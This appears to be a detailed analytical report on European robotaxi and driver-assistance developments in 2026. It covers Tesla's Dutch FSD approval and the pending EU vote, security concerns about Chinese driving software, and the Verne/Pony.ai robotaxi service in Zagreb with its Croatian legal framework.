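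This is why companies point to their record elsewhere. Waymo says its cars have had over 90% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers where it operates in the United States. In *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), the London Assembly Transport Committee was "unconvinced" that such results would carry over to London's complex roads. Jeff Tumlin, who ran San Francisco's transport agency when robotaxis arrived there, had questioned the safety claims themselves in evidence to the committee. The committee's doubt about London is reasonable, but the American figures are still worth considering because they come from cars with no operator on board, which nobody has yet tried in London.

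The committee also heard about cars hesitating or making unexpected manoeuvres, and about poor coordination with emergency services. The cars on trial cannot take a wheelchair, and there would be no driver to help a disabled passenger get in. The committee had heard no convincing plan for a passenger who falls ill or is assaulted during a ride. Waymo replies that removing the driver also solves some problems, because about 60% of British guide-dog owners say that ride-hailing drivers have turned them away. It has set up an advisory group with ten British organisations, most of them charities for disabled or older people.

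In a YouGov poll for the committee, 42% of Londoners opposed the introduction of robotaxis and 29% supported it. Most respondents had probably never ridden in one, so opinion may change with experience, but for now TfL has little reason to hurry.

### Baidu, WeRide and the smaller projects

Baidu, best known for its search engine, runs a robotaxi service in China called Apollo Go. In July 2025 it agreed to put its cars on Uber's app outside China and the United States, starting in Asia and the Middle East. A few weeks later it agreed with Lyft, which had just bought Freenow, to bring its cars to Germany and Britain in 2026. In December 2025 Uber and Lyft said they would test Chinese robotaxis in Britain in 2026, according to a BBC report that the Greater London Authority cites. So Uber planned to offer both Wayve's and Baidu's cars in London. In September 2026 Baidu was still preparing its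 London service.

In Switzerland, Baidu and PostBus, the bus company of the Swiss postal service, announced a project called AmiGo in October 2025 for parts of the cantons of St. Gallen, Appenzell Ausserrhoden and Appenzell Innerrhoden. It was to begin with safety operators and no passengers, and PostBus planned to open a regular service by the first quarter of 2027. The region is hilly and thinly populated, and its scattered villages are expensive to serve by bus. The project is closer to Volkswagen's plan to sell to public transport operators than to Uber's business in big cities.

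WeRide has gone further towards removing the operator. It is working with the Swiss railway company SBB and the cantons of Zurich and Aargau in the Furttal, a valley of small towns northwest of Zurich. In November 2025, WeRide announced that it had received a Swiss permit for driverless robotaxis there, and the partners planned to admit passengers during 2026. Although the area is small, the permit is significant because the authorities accepted that the car could drive on public roads without anyone in it. The permit covers only approved routes in Switzerland, so WeRide needs separate permission from Slovakia and Denmark, where it also plans to operate.

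The ride-hailing company Bolt, which already had a partnership with Pony.ai, is also working with Nvidia, so like Uber it does not rely on a single developer. The much smaller company Bliq has won an approval in Finland but, like WeRide, would need separate permission for driverless rides elsewhere.

### The dispute over Chinese driving systems

Some of the first robotaxis in European cities depend on Chinese software from Pony.ai, Momenta, Baidu and WeRide. Critics worry that the cars could collect information for the Chinese state or that someone in China could disable them. Some of these worries are based on documented facts, while others are about what might happen.

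A robotaxi's cameras and lidar record the street in every direction, including faces, number plates and building entrances. The app collects the passenger's name, payment details and trips, and the car may also record sound or video inside. This applies to Waymo's cars as well as Baidu's. The developer has a legitimate reason to want the recordings, because engineers improve the software by studying moments when the car hesitated or braked hard. If those engineers work in Beijing or Guangzhou, they will want recordings from Zagreb or Zurich.

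Under EU data protection law, letting staff in China view data stored on a European server counts as a transfer to China. In May 2025 the Irish data protection authority fined TikTok €530 million, largely because the company had not shown that Europeans' data had protection equivalent to the EU's when employees in China accessed them remotely. TikTok had also told the authority that it did not store such data in China, but later discovered that it had stored some there. The case shows why regulators may want to check a company's assurances for themselves.

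China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work. The authorities could use it to demand recordings from a robotaxi developer, though the law is not evidence that they have done so. The practical risk is probably small for most passengers, but it is greater for a car that passes a military base or regularly takes an official home.

Remote access raises a different problem. Software updates are its most powerful form, ahead of remote assistance. Whoever can install new driving software on a fleet could, in principle, stop every car at once or change how the cars behave. An attacker who broke into the update system could do the same, regardless of the developer's home country.

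The best-documented European case concerns buses. In 2025 Ruter, Oslo's public transport company, examined a bus from the Chinese maker Yutong and one from the Dutch maker VDL inside a mine, where no outside signal could reach them. It found that Yutong could access its buses over the mobile network for updates and diagnostics, including the battery and power supply controls, so in theory it could stop a bus or make it unusable. Ruter found no sign that Yutong had done this, and the cameras were not connected to the internet. A robotaxi is more exposed than these buses because its software also steers and brakes, and a driverless one has nobody on board to take over.

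European rules already cover part of this. Two United Nations regulations require carmakers to show that they manage cyber risks and control software updates before ordinary new cars can get type approval. Cars on national test permits may not have gone through the full procedure, so much depends on each country's requirements. In Britain, operators must pass checks on cyber and security resilience before carrying passengers under the new permits, according to TaxiPoint. None of these rules excludes a supplier because it is Chinese. The United States, by contrast, is banning Chinese driving software from new connected cars, starting with the 2027 model year.

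The European Commission moved some way in that direction in January 2026. It proposed revising the EU's Cybersecurity Act to let the EU name high-risk suppliers and restrict their products in 18 critical sectors, including connected and automated vehicles. The European Parliament and the member states must agree to the proposal. Even the possibility of restrictions matters for Verne or PostBus, because a company that has adapted its depots, maps and staff training to one developer's system would lose much of that work if it had to switch.

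The Chinese developers' partnerships address some of these objections. In Zagreb, Verne owns the cars and deals with the authorities, and in eastern Switzerland PostBus is responsible for the service. A European company can keep the recordings on its own servers, decide who may open them and take the cars off the road if something seems wrong. Pejković says the Zagreb cars can drive without an internet connection, which suggests that they don't need a constant link to China.

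But owning the cars does not give Verne control of the software. To have that control, it would have to inspect each update before installing it, and few fleet operators could find a hidden function in a modern driving system. Refusing updates would be worse, because the developer also uses them to repair dangerous faults. A stronger safeguard would be to have an independent European body test and approve each version before any car could install it. This would slow down repairs. The same safeguard would make just as much sense for American software.

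## Tesla's driver assistance in the Netherlands and the EU vote

Tesla's software reached far more European cars in 2026 than all the robotaxi projects together. By mid-June, nearly 40,000 cars in the Netherlands had FSD (Supervised), a Level 2 system that needs a human driver, so none of them was a robotaxi.

### The application of March 2026

When the Zagreb partners announced their service on 26 March, Tesla was still waiting for a decision from the RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority. Tesla and the RDW had agreed that Tesla would show in February 2026 that its system met the requirements. The RDW warned in November 2025 that this date might slip, and it did. On 20 March Tesla announced that the final vehicle tests were complete. It had also submitted its documents for approval under UN Regulation 171, with exemptions under Article 39, according to MarkLines' *Tesla completes final vehicle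 testing phase for full self-driving (Supervised) with RDW*. The RDW confirmed that the assessment was in its last phase and said that Tesla had "once again" named a date for the decision.

UN Regulation 171 covers Level 2 systems. For a robotaxi, Tesla would normally have had to apply under Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 and show that the car can drive without help from anyone inside. Jukka Juhola, a specialist at the Finnish transport agency Traficom (2026), called monitoring and intervention by the driver "the system's primary means of risk management", so the system would lack its main safeguard without a driver.

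Tesla also didn't need a service area, a fleet operator or permission to carry passengers, because its customers drive their own cars. It offers robotaxi rides in the United States, which may be one reason people confuse its driver assistance with a robotaxi service.

### What the RDW approved on 10 April

The approval covered software version 2026.3.6, according to The Next Web (2026), and applied only to Teslas with the latest generation of hardware, which were at most about two years old. The system can steer, brake, accelerate and start manoeuvres such as lane changes by itself in towns, on country roads and on motorways. Cameras track the driver's eyes, and the warnings for inattention include sounds and vibrations.

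Much of this falls under UN Regulation 171, which requires manufacturers to take measures against drivers relying too much on the system (Electrek, 2026). According to the text on EUR-Lex, manufacturers must design the system to follow national traffic rules in any manoeuvre it starts, while it only assists in manoeuvres the driver starts.

Tesla needed Article 39 for the features that conflict with existing rules. Traficom describes three departures from those rules. First, Tesla's drivers may let go of the wheel both on motorways and on other roads, whereas drivers of other approved cars, for example those with Ford's BlueCruise, could do so only on motorways. Second, the system may match its speed to the surrounding traffic when it is unsure of the speed limit. Third, Tesla received several individual exemptions because the rules assume separate functions, while Tesla uses an end-to-end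 system, a single neural network like Wayve's.

In *ADAS L2 developments*, RDW officials Gouweleeuw and Mostert (2026) explain why such a network may not meet every requirement of Regulation 171. Engineers can program a maximum value for a manoeuvre into a conventional system, but a learned network may have no single number to change, so binding it to specific limits can be impractical. Repeating a test is also less informative, because a slight difference in light or position can change the network's response. The RDW therefore combined several kinds of evidence. It audited Tesla's organisation, reviewed the safety concept, checked the simulation tools and tested the cars on a track and on public roads, where they had to pass what the officials call a "driving behaviour exam".

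Press reports often mentioned only one of the approval's two legal bases. The Next Web wrote that the RDW had approved the system under Regulation 171, while heise's *Tesla's FSD approved in the Netherlands* (2026) named Article 39. The exemptions under Article 39 made the approval provisional and limited it to the Netherlands. heise noted that a Dutch driver would probably have had to switch the system off at the border.

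### The RDW's tests and Tesla's data

The RDW examined the system for more than 18 months. Its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, published in June after questions in the Dutch parliament, reports more than 3,000 hours of testing and more than 1,000 test runs. The tests took place on test tracks and public roads, in busy city traffic and in extreme weather. The RDW also used data from 1.8 million kilometres driven with the system in Europe.

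Most of those kilometres must have come from Tesla, because a car would have to average 600 km/h to cover 1.8 million kilometres in 3,000 hours. At a more realistic 50 km/h, it would cover 150,000 kilometres. The RDW said it had checked how Tesla collected the data, whether they were complete and accurate, and whether Tesla's statistical analysis was sound. These are serious checks, but they are not equivalent to collecting the data independently.

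The RDW compared the safety of test cars using the system with that of the most recent Teslas without it. This was sensible, because a comparison with the average car on the road would have attributed the benefits of better brakes and newer safety equipment to the system. But the drivers probably differed too. Tesla's own drivers carried out the trials in Finland, and professional test drivers are likely to watch the system more closely than ordinary owners. If such drivers also drove the test cars in the RDW's comparison, part of any safety advantage may have come from them. The RDW did not publish the results, saying that manufacturers share commercially sensitive information during an approval.

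The RDW's public conclusion became weaker. In April it wrote that close monitoring of the driver made the system "safer than other driver assistance systems". In June it used nearly the same sentence but called the system "at least as safe as" the others. The later wording is closer to Article 39, which legally requires at least equivalent safety, and may simply have been more careful. In neither version did the RDW compare the system with a person driving a modern car without it, which is the comparison most other road users would care about.

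The June explanation followed a dispute about Tesla's figures. NL Times' *Researchers say Tesla overstated self-driving safety claim in Dutch approval process* (2026) reports that Tesla had given the RDW its own published safety statistics, and that independent researchers told Reuters these amounted to misleading marketing. The RDW and the Dutch infrastructure minister, Vincent Karremans, replied that Tesla had not misled the authority, according to NL Times' *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data* (2026). Both sides could be right, since Tesla's public statistics may be poor evidence while the RDW may have based its decision on the European data that it checked. Tesla's announcement of the approval mentioned "billions of kilometres", presumably driven worldwide, but the RDW's 1.8 million European kilometres are less than 0.2% of even one billion.

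### What 24 million kilometres can show

The RDW also reported in June that the nearly 40,000 Dutch cars had driven about 24 million kilometres since the approval "without any relevant incidents". That is about 600 kilometres per car in a little over two months, less than most people drive, so the figure may count only distance with the system switched on. The RDW's wording is unclear on this.

A record without incidents limits how high the risk could plausibly be, though it cannot prove that the risk is zero. Suppose incidents happen independently at an average rate of *r* per kilometre. The chance of seeing none in *n* kilometres is e^(−*rn*), which falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3, so with 95% confidence the true rate is no higher than 3/*n*. For 24 million kilometres, the limit is one incident per 8 million kilometres.

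Whether that is reassuring depends on the type of incident. The Netherlands has roughly 700 road deaths a year over about 140 billion kilometres of motor traffic, or one death per 200 million kilometres. The limit of one per 8 million is 25 times as high. At the ordinary Dutch rate, the Teslas would be expected to have 0.12 fatal accidents over that distance, with an 89% chance of none. If the system made driving ten times as deadly, there would still be a 30% chance of none. The record therefore provides almost no evidence on whether the system saves lives or causes deaths.

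The cars would need to drive about 600 million kilometres without a death to show with the same confidence that their death rate is no higher than average. At the pace of those first months, that would take more than four years. A rollout across the EU would produce the evidence sooner, but it would also expose more people to any risk.

The figure is more useful for common accidents. If Dutch drivers had one injury crash per 2 million kilometres, for example, they would have about 12 in 24 million, and a record of none would be strong evidence in Tesla's favour. But this comparison works only if the RDW counts every injury crash as "relevant", and it did not define the word in its June explanation. The term clearly does not cover every mistake, since in April a Dutch user posted a video of his Tesla crossing a solid white line to change lanes.

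As in the robotaxi trials with safety operators, the record does not include crashes that a human prevented, so we would also need to know how often drivers take over. The RDW gave no takeover figures in its next public update, according to NodoZone's *La RDW hace balance del FSD de Tesla en Países Bajos* (2026). By 1 December, the RDW knew of no relevant incidents that had required it to intervene, but it did not say how far the cars had driven by then. Tesla has to report to the RDW monthly instead of yearly, so the RDW probably knows much more than it has published.

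### The objections

The most persistent critic has been the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a Brussels road safety group. Its main worry is that people are bad at supervising a machine, and get worse at it the better the machine seems to work. A driver who has to correct the car every five minutes stays alert, but one who has had no trouble for three weeks starts to think about something else. In *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge*, ETSC argues that monitoring drivers can reduce this effect but not remove it.

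Some evidence for this comes from the United States. In March 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents there, concluded that over-reliance on assisted driving had contributed to two fatal crashes, both involving Ford's BlueCruise rather than Tesla's system. Its head, Jennifer Homendy, said such systems work "primarily as convenience features rather than safety enhancements". ETSC also cites American insurance researchers who found little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes. Any safety benefit would have to be additional to that of automatic emergency braking and lane-keeping, which are already compulsory in new European cars.

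The RDW responds that it requires continuous and strict monitoring of the driver. In *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026), ETSC asked how well this works, including whether a driver must have one hand or both ready, what happens if one hand is holding a phone, and how much longer drivers take to react when their hands are off the wheel. It also asked how the RDW had assessed drivers' behaviour after weeks or months of use. The last question is especially important because complacency takes time to develop, so a short test may not reveal it.

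Traficom also noted that a driver who wants to take over must first move a hand to a wheel that may be turning, while still watching the traffic. At 80 km/h, a car travels 11 metres in half a second. Some Teslas also have an unusually shaped wheel, which can be harder to grip. Since the system sometimes reacts faster than a person, the driver may have to recognise a mistake before it becomes obvious. Tesla's manual warns that the car may suddenly make unexpected manoeuvres.

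A more specific concern about Finnish roads was that the system can overtake on two-way stretches, where bends and hills may hide oncoming cars from its cameras. If the Tesla and an oncoming car are both doing 100 km/h, they approach each other at 56 metres per second, so an eight-second overtaking manoeuvre needs more than 400 metres of clear road. Tesla says in its manual that the system does not work optimally on roads with sharp curves.

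However, Traficom also found that the software often made safer decisions than a human driver, coped with difficult weather and could reduce accidents caused by human error. Its criticism is more convincing because it had granted Tesla test permits for several years and had no general objection to automation.

ETSC also pointed to two US federal investigations. One concerns traffic violations, including driving through red lights. The other concerns whether the system detects when glare or something else impairs its cameras, and warns the driver. The RDW fairly points out that the European software differs from the American, but glare affects cameras in much the same way in both places. The RDW's reply would be stronger if it explained publicly how the European version deals with impaired cameras.

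Tesla's main argument for the system is that it saves lives. According to *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software* (Stan, 2026), experts who examined Tesla's methodology for Reuters concluded that the company's study gave no evidence for this claim. The claim could still be true, but Tesla was asking for an exemption from existing safety rules, so it was up to Tesla to provide the evidence.

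Other objections concern how the EU makes the decision. The member states vote in the TCMV, which meets in private and gives outside groups no formal way to take part. ETSC's *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* (2026) argues that the vote affects much more than one carmaker, because approval would oblige the Commission to adapt the general rules. Traficom expects this to take about two years, after which other manufacturers could use the technology too. ETSC therefore asked for a public discussion before any vote. Britain and Japan had also asked to pause work on expanding the UN rules for Level 2 systems, to allow time to learn from the systems already on the road.

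ETSC is right that the vote is important, but a mandatory rule change would have the advantage of preventing Tesla from keeping an exemption that its competitors lack. Mercedes, for example, would presumably like to offer similar functions in its own Level 2 system for city streets.

Tesla's conduct added to the distrust. *Tesla FSD in Europa* (Schröder, 2026) reports that internal emails showed how the company pressured the RDW during the assessment, and a Reuters investigation in October described its lobbying across Europe. This pressure does not prove that the RDW lowered its standards. The authority missed the February target, which suggests that Tesla could not set the date by itself.

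### A lower speed margin and a new name

Governments worried most that drivers could set the system to exceed the speed limit by up to 50%. On a 50 km/h street, that allowed up to 75 km/h, a speed at which a car must lose 2.25 times as much energy to stop.

Tesla told the authorities that it allowed the margin because the system sometimes misreads the limit and could then drive too slowly, and because a car that keeps strictly to the limit can disrupt faster traffic. According to Traficom, the car did not always drive at the higher speed, because the system still adapted to the situation. But the margin also let drivers speed on purpose. The risk of misreading a sign might justify some leeway, but hardly a general option to drive past a school at 75 km/h.

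The Swedish Transport Administration wrote to the TCMV on 30 April that the EU should not approve the system unless Tesla removed its ability to ignore speed limits, as reported in Claims Journal's *Sweden May Oppose Tesla’s Supervised Self-Driving Tech in Europe Over Speeding Concerns* (2026). France raised concerns about speed and driver monitoring. It initially said it would oppose the system as it stood, then announced its own tests in September.

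Germany's transport minister, Steffen Bilger, met Tesla in September, and they agreed on a margin of 10%. His ministry considered the name Full Self-Driving misleading, and Tesla offered to call the system Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe. On 6 October Bilger announced that Germany would push for quick approval across the EU. If that failed, he said, Germany would look at what it could do alone.

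*Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) reports that the RDW approved the lower margin on 3 November at Tesla's request. *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (凤凰网, 2026) adds that the margin now returns to zero every time the driver starts the car, and that other speed-related functions are off by default. On a 50 km/h street, a driver can set at most 55 km/h. The RDW decided that the changes did not harm the system's driving and that the existing approval could remain unchanged.

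On 16 November the RDW approved further restrictions, including a requirement to hold the wheel above 130 km/h, according to *Fini les excès de vitesse, Tesla met à jour son FSD* (San Vicente, 2026). The wheel requirement will probably matter most in Germany, where parts of the motorway network have no speed limit. The system also now warns inattentive drivers earlier.

The RDW said the new name was Tesla's own initiative. It is still a real improvement, because the word "Supervised" in brackets did little to correct the impression that "Full Self-Driving" gave. The changes suggest that the critics had a point. The RDW had approved the 50% margin in April, and it was reduced only after other countries objected.

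### National recognition and a vote in Brussels

While the EU discussion continued, several countries accepted the Dutch approval on their own territory. Belgium, Denmark, Estonia and Lithuania had done so by 12 June, when ETSC wrote to most of the remaining governments and asked them to wait. Latvia followed in October. Croatia also accepted the approval, although it had questioned the speed margin.

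Italy joined in November and was the most populous country to do so. By then the system was legal in 12 of the 27 member states, including the Netherlands. Some reports list twelve countries besides the Netherlands, but NodoZone lists eleven, which fits Reuters' "nearly a dozen".

A country that recognises the Dutch approval has decided only about its own roads. It has not voted in the TCMV and may still vote against the final text there. Prior (2026) reported Italy's decision under a headline that put Tesla "three EU votes short" of approval, apparently counting recognitions as votes because 12 and 3 make 15. A country can also support EU approval without first allowing the system at home. By early December, Germany and France had both promised to vote yes, but neither had recognised the Dutch approval.

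Sweden shows that a clear statement from a national authority may not settle a country's vote. The Swedish Transport Administration opposed the system in its original form. But *Svar på fråga 2025/26:889 av Rickard Nordin (C)*, the government's answer to a member of parliament, says the government wants EU-wide approvals for systems such as Tesla's after their safety has been evaluated.

Approval needs yes votes from at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population, or about 293 million of its roughly 450 million people. Abstentions do not count towards either threshold. Small countries can help Tesla reach 15 states but add little to the population total. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania together have about 6 million people, or 1.4% of the EU's population.

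The system is already legal in the Netherlands, Belgium, Denmark, Estonia, Lithuania, Latvia, Croatia and Italy, among other countries. If these eight all voted yes, they would represent about 105 million people, or 23% of the EU's population. Germany and France would raise this to 57%. Tesla would then need five more states with a combined population of about 36 million. Four could be the other countries that have accepted the approval, and the fifth could be Spain or Poland, either of which has enough people to bring the total past 65%.

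Under the same rules, Germany and France were so important because blocking a decision takes at least four states with more than 35% of the EU's population. The two have about 34% together, so they could have stopped the approval with Sweden and any fourth country. Without them, and if the eight countries above vote yes, opponents would need states with more than four-fifths of the remaining 17 states' combined population.

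France's transport minister, Philippe Tabarot, announced only on 4 December that France would vote for approval, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026). His ministry had asked Tesla to monitor the system more closely in France and respond quickly to reports from French drivers. A day earlier, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had told shareholders that he expected EU approval in December. He has been too optimistic about such dates before, but this time the two largest member states supported approval.

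The expected date of the EU vote has moved repeatedly. In April ETSC feared a decision within weeks, and in June Traficom expected one in October. The committee discussed the file at two meetings without voting. The next meeting was moved from 1 December to 7 December and then to 15 December, according to *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15* (Faisal, 2026). The Commission gave no reason for the delays. Its draft agenda for 15 December listed a possible vote for the first time.

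A vote is still not certain. *Tesla Assisted Driving* (Jakobi, 2026) describes a letter in which the Commission wrote that everyone involved considered further technical changes necessary to resolve safety concerns. The Netherlands had submitted a revised list of changes on 10 November, and some of them may be the restrictions that the RDW approved six days later. If governments want further changes, Tesla may have to revise the software again before they vote, or the Commission may attach conditions to the approval.

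If the member states approve the system, Tesla can offer it in all 27 countries. If they reject it, the national approvals will end after six months, and Tesla will have to switch off a function that tens of thousands of drivers are used to. This may influence the vote, since each national recognition has added owners who would be angry about a refusal.

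## Zagreb from August to December 2026

By early December 2026, anyone in Zagreb with the Uber app could be offered a robotaxi, but all paid rides still had a safety operator on board. Verne and Pony.ai had been carrying invited passengers without one since 10 September. Verne expected to open driverless rides to the public in 2027. The city first had to change its traffic rules, and Croatian media reported the city's proposed changes on 3 December.

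### Ordering a robotaxi through Uber

Verne's cars appeared in the Uber app on 19 August. They were the first self-driving cars Uber had offered in Europe, according to The Next Web's *Uber’s first European AV rides go live in Zagreb*. A licensed operator supervised each ride. Net.hr's *RevoIucija na zagrebačkim ulicama* (2026) described this supervision as part of a gradual introduction.

Passengers order an UberX or Comfort ride as usual. If one of Verne's cars is available, the app shows its details and explains how to start and end the ride. The whole trip must be within the service area, so a passenger in the city centre can get a robotaxi to the airport but not to Samobor, a town about 20 kilometres to the west.

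Verne coordinates the cars across its own app and Uber's, so the launch brought in customers without adding any cars. The companies did not say how many cars Zagreb had by then or when they would start running without operators on board.

The launch removed one good objection to calling the service commercial. In the spring, customers had needed Verne's approval and most applicants were on a waiting list, whereas Uber's customers didn't need approval or have to join a waiting list. But Uber bookings are a poor measure of demand for robotaxis, because someone who orders an UberX and gets a self-driving car may have just wanted a ride.

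### The plan for more than 2,000 cars

In March the three companies had spoken of "thousands of robotaxis" without giving a number. Pony.ai gave one in the companies' release of 10 September, *Pony.ai and Verne Kick Off Fully Driverless Robotaxi Test Rides in Zagreb* (2026), where it listed "plans with Uber to deploy more than 2,000 vehicles across Europe" among its recent partnerships. These partnerships covered more than 4,000 cars outside China, so Europe accounted for about half.

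Sia (2026), in *Pony.ai, Verne begin fully driverless Robotaxi passenger trials in Zagreb*, called the plans an agreement. The companies used a weaker word, and their release did not give a signing date, delivery schedule or list of cities, or say who would buy the cars. In August the partners had promised to name the next cities later in the year. Oslobođenje reported in October that tests had already begun in some of them but did not name any.

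The release mentions only Pony.ai and Uber in connection with the 2,000 cars, though some reports treat the figure as Verne's goal. It adds that the mix of partners can vary by market. Verne would therefore have to win the work of running the cars in each new city, where Uber could choose another fleet operator. A smooth service in Zagreb is Verne's best argument for winning more of that work.

The plan makes sense only if the cars become driverless. A car that runs 14 hours a day, as Verne's did in April, is on the road for 98 hours a week and needs about two and a half full-time operators. A fleet of 2,000 cars would need almost 5,000 people to sit in them. If one person in an operations centre could look after ten cars, fewer than 500 would be enough.

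Verne planned a fleet of 30 cars in Zagreb, so 2,000 cars would be enough for about 67 fleets of that size. The EU's small-series limit would allow 2,000 cars over two years even if they were all of one type, so finding cities, depots and money is probably harder than staying within the limit.

### The first rides without an operator

On 10 September Verne and Pony.ai began driverless test rides with passengers. The 22-kilometre route links the airport with Verne's headquarters in Buzin, a business district on the southern edge of the city. The headquarters and the airport are about 6 kilometres apart in a straight line, so the 22 kilometres probably include the return trip. The companies wanted to add routes over the following months until they covered the whole service area.

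Reports disagreed on who could take these rides. Popa wrote that passengers booked them through the Uber app. The companies' release refers to "invited passengers", and Poslovni dnevnik's *Verne i Pony.ai započeli potpuno autonomne testne vožnje u Zagrebu* (2026) states that the rides were not commercial and would not be available in either app at this stage. Matanović (2026), in *Zagrebom od danas voze taksiji bez ikoga za volanom*, and Avto-magazin's *Zagreb naredil velik korak proti robotaksijem* (2026) agree with the release. Popa was wrong, but the mistake is understandable because the same release describes Uber's role in the partnership as giving passengers access to the service. In September 2026, people who booked through Uber could get a robotaxi with an operator, but only passengers invited by the companies could ride without one.

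The companies called the rides a European first, a claim that covers only robotaxis carrying passengers on public roads with no operator on board. EasyMile had already offered a driverless shuttle, and WeRide had received a Swiss permit for driverless robotaxis ten months earlier. The rides were still progress for Verne, which had told AFP in May that it aimed to remove the operator by the end of the year and had now done so on one route.

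The case for removing the operator rested mostly on Pony.ai's record in China, where it had driven more than 40 million kilometres without operators. The Zagreb fleet had covered a little over 200,000 kilometres, all with an operator. The companies also cited the car's "fail-operational" design, which means it has the backup systems to stop safely after a fault without an operator.

The first route was a cautious choice. Trams do not run to Buzin or the airport, so the cars could avoid them. Pony.ai's chief executive, James Peng, had said the cars would have to adapt to trams, among other features of Zagreb. Driving without an operator in the old centre will be harder.

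### Help from outside the car

Matanović reports that Verne's staff watch the driverless cars only from a distance. Croatian law defines this role. The government's final bill to amend the Road Safety Act, *Konačni prijedlog zakona o izmjenama i dopunama Zakona o sigurnosti prometa* (Vlada Republike Hrvatske, 2024), calls the person a remote intervention operator and, like the EU's approval rules, states that this operator does not drive.

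When the car is stuck behind an obstacle, the remote operator can confirm the manoeuvre the system proposes, but only while the car is stationary. The operator can also change the route or the stopping place, order the car to stop safely, switch the system off and help passengers in an emergency.

If a fault has forced the car to stop but it can still move, the operator may tell it to creep to a suitable place nearby at no more than 6 km/h. At that speed, a car takes 30 seconds to move 50 metres. Moving the car would matter most on a tram line, where trams can't go around it and a whole row of them can be held up.

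The bill requires remote operators to hold a driving licence and a special qualification, and to work from Croatia, so Pony.ai could not use remote operators in China. This addresses part of the concern about foreign control of robotaxis, but the rule does not cover software updates, which give a developer far more power over a car than remote operation does.

The connection between the car and its remote operator can also fail. *Pravilnik o izmjenama i dopunama Pravilnika o tehničkim uvjetima vozila*, a 2024 draft ordinance on the government's consultation site, e-Savjetovanja, would require this data link to be protected. If the link broke for more than 60 seconds, the car would have to stop safely. Verne's chief executive, Marko Pejković, said in March that the car can drive without an internet connection. The draft rule would let it do so for only a minute, or about 1.3 kilometres at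 80 km/h, the maximum speed Verne allows.

Braking at 4 metres per second squared, the car needs about 62 metres to stop from 80 km/h, compared with 163 metres from its technical maximum of 130 km/h. At the lower speed, the sensors therefore need to cover less road and the system has more time to deal with a mistake. The limit makes no difference on most city streets, where the cars have to drive more slowly anyway, but on motorways it makes them slower than other traffic.

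Verne mapped the tram tracks, among other features, to adapt the system to Zagreb. The tracks are especially useful to the software because trams can only follow them, so the map shows where a tram will go. But a tram needs much more room to brake than a car, and it may swing out over the next lane in a bend.

The draft ordinance would also require a driverless car to recognise officials, such as police officers, and follow their instructions. The company would have to prove that the car can do this when applying for its passenger transport licence.

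### More than 5,000 rides

In mid-October Verne said it had completed more than 5,000 rides since April, or about 27 a day. With the roughly ten cars it had in spring, that is fewer than three rides per car per day, which a busy taxi driver could complete in a couple of hours. At Verne's introductory fare of €1.99, 5,000 rides would bring in about €10,000 over six months, though rides booked through Uber may have earned more.

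The distance figures also suggest that the service was still mostly a test. By 10 September the fleet had driven more than 200,000 kilometres. Even if it had completed 5,000 rides by then, each as long as the 17.4-kilometre trip that Pejković posted in the spring, customers would have been on board for only 87,000 kilometres. The cars must have spent most of the distance driving to customers, testing or collecting data.

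Passengers gave the service an average rating of 4.7 out of 5. The September release gives no figures for collisions or for how often operators took over. Filip Cindrić, Verne's operations director, said in May that no collisions had been reported, but the fleet had driven only tens of thousands of kilometres by then. Even 200,000 kilometres without a collision would show only, with 95% confidence, that the cars average no more than one collision per 67,000 kilometres, which many motorists take five years to drive.

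In October, journalists from the Croatian news agency Hina rode in the driverless car from Buzin to the airport. Oslobođenje reports that the car obeyed signs and traffic lights, respected pedestrian crossings and went through junctions without sudden braking. It would not set off until the doors were closed and the passengers had fastened their seat belts. Like the press rides in May, this was a single trip on a route the company knows well.

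Verne planned to increase the fleet to 30 cars. If each carried 15 customers a day, they would complete 5,000 rides in 11 days, and the company would learn much more about demand and rare problems. Waiting times should also fall, because the cars would be closer together. *First driverless robotaxi in Europe* (Alvarez, 2026) gives the service area as more than 100 square kilometres, so there would be about one car for every 3 square kilometres, compared with one for every 9 in April.

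It is less clear how far the driverless part will extend. Oslobođenje wrote that Verne wanted to expand the routes to "more than 100 kilometres" across Zagreb. If that means kilometres of road, it is almost five times the first route but only a small part of the city's street network. The reporter may instead have meant the 100 square kilometres of the service area, which would be a much bigger expansion. Company employees were to use the expanded driverless service first, and the public in 2027.

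### What Croatian law allows

Croatia changed one law on road safety and another on passenger transport in late 2024 to allow fully automated vehicles, according to tportal's *Zagreb mijenja pravila za Rimčeve robotaksije* (2026). Verne could start testing before it could sell driverless rides because a commercial service needs permissions that a test does not.

The September rides ran under the rules for testing prototypes, according to Alvarez. The government's road safety bill allows such tests with number plates that a company can move from one car to another. The tests may take place only in an area approved by the body that manages the roads. Outside it, the company also needs the transport ministry's consent. These limits help explain why Verne began with a fixed route instead of serving the whole city.

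The bill also makes the car's owner, in this case Verne, responsible for traffic offences unless somebody hacks the car or another party is to blame. In its explanatory notes, the government gives the example of an offence caused by a defect in the driving system, for which the software maker would pay the fine. A separate law on compulsory insurance covers compensation for crash victims. If a car leaves its approved area, its owner can be fined between €10,000 and €132,000, and after a repeat offence the authorities can temporarily seize the car.

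Anyone who deliberately obstructs a fully automated car, for instance by stepping in front of it to make it brake, can be fined €1,000 to €5,000.

The bill gives the authorities much better evidence than the public has. The owner must store data whenever an operator intervenes, the car brings itself to a safe stop, an accident happens or the car unexpectedly changes lanes or turns, and the interior ministry can demand this data. But the owner has to keep it for only 30 days, unless it is evidence in legal proceedings, so the ministry would have to collect it regularly to find out whether the cars were improving.

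If an incident seriously endangers safety, the ministry can ban a whole type of driverless car until the fault is fixed. All of Verne's robotaxis are the same type, so one bad accident could stop its entire driverless service.

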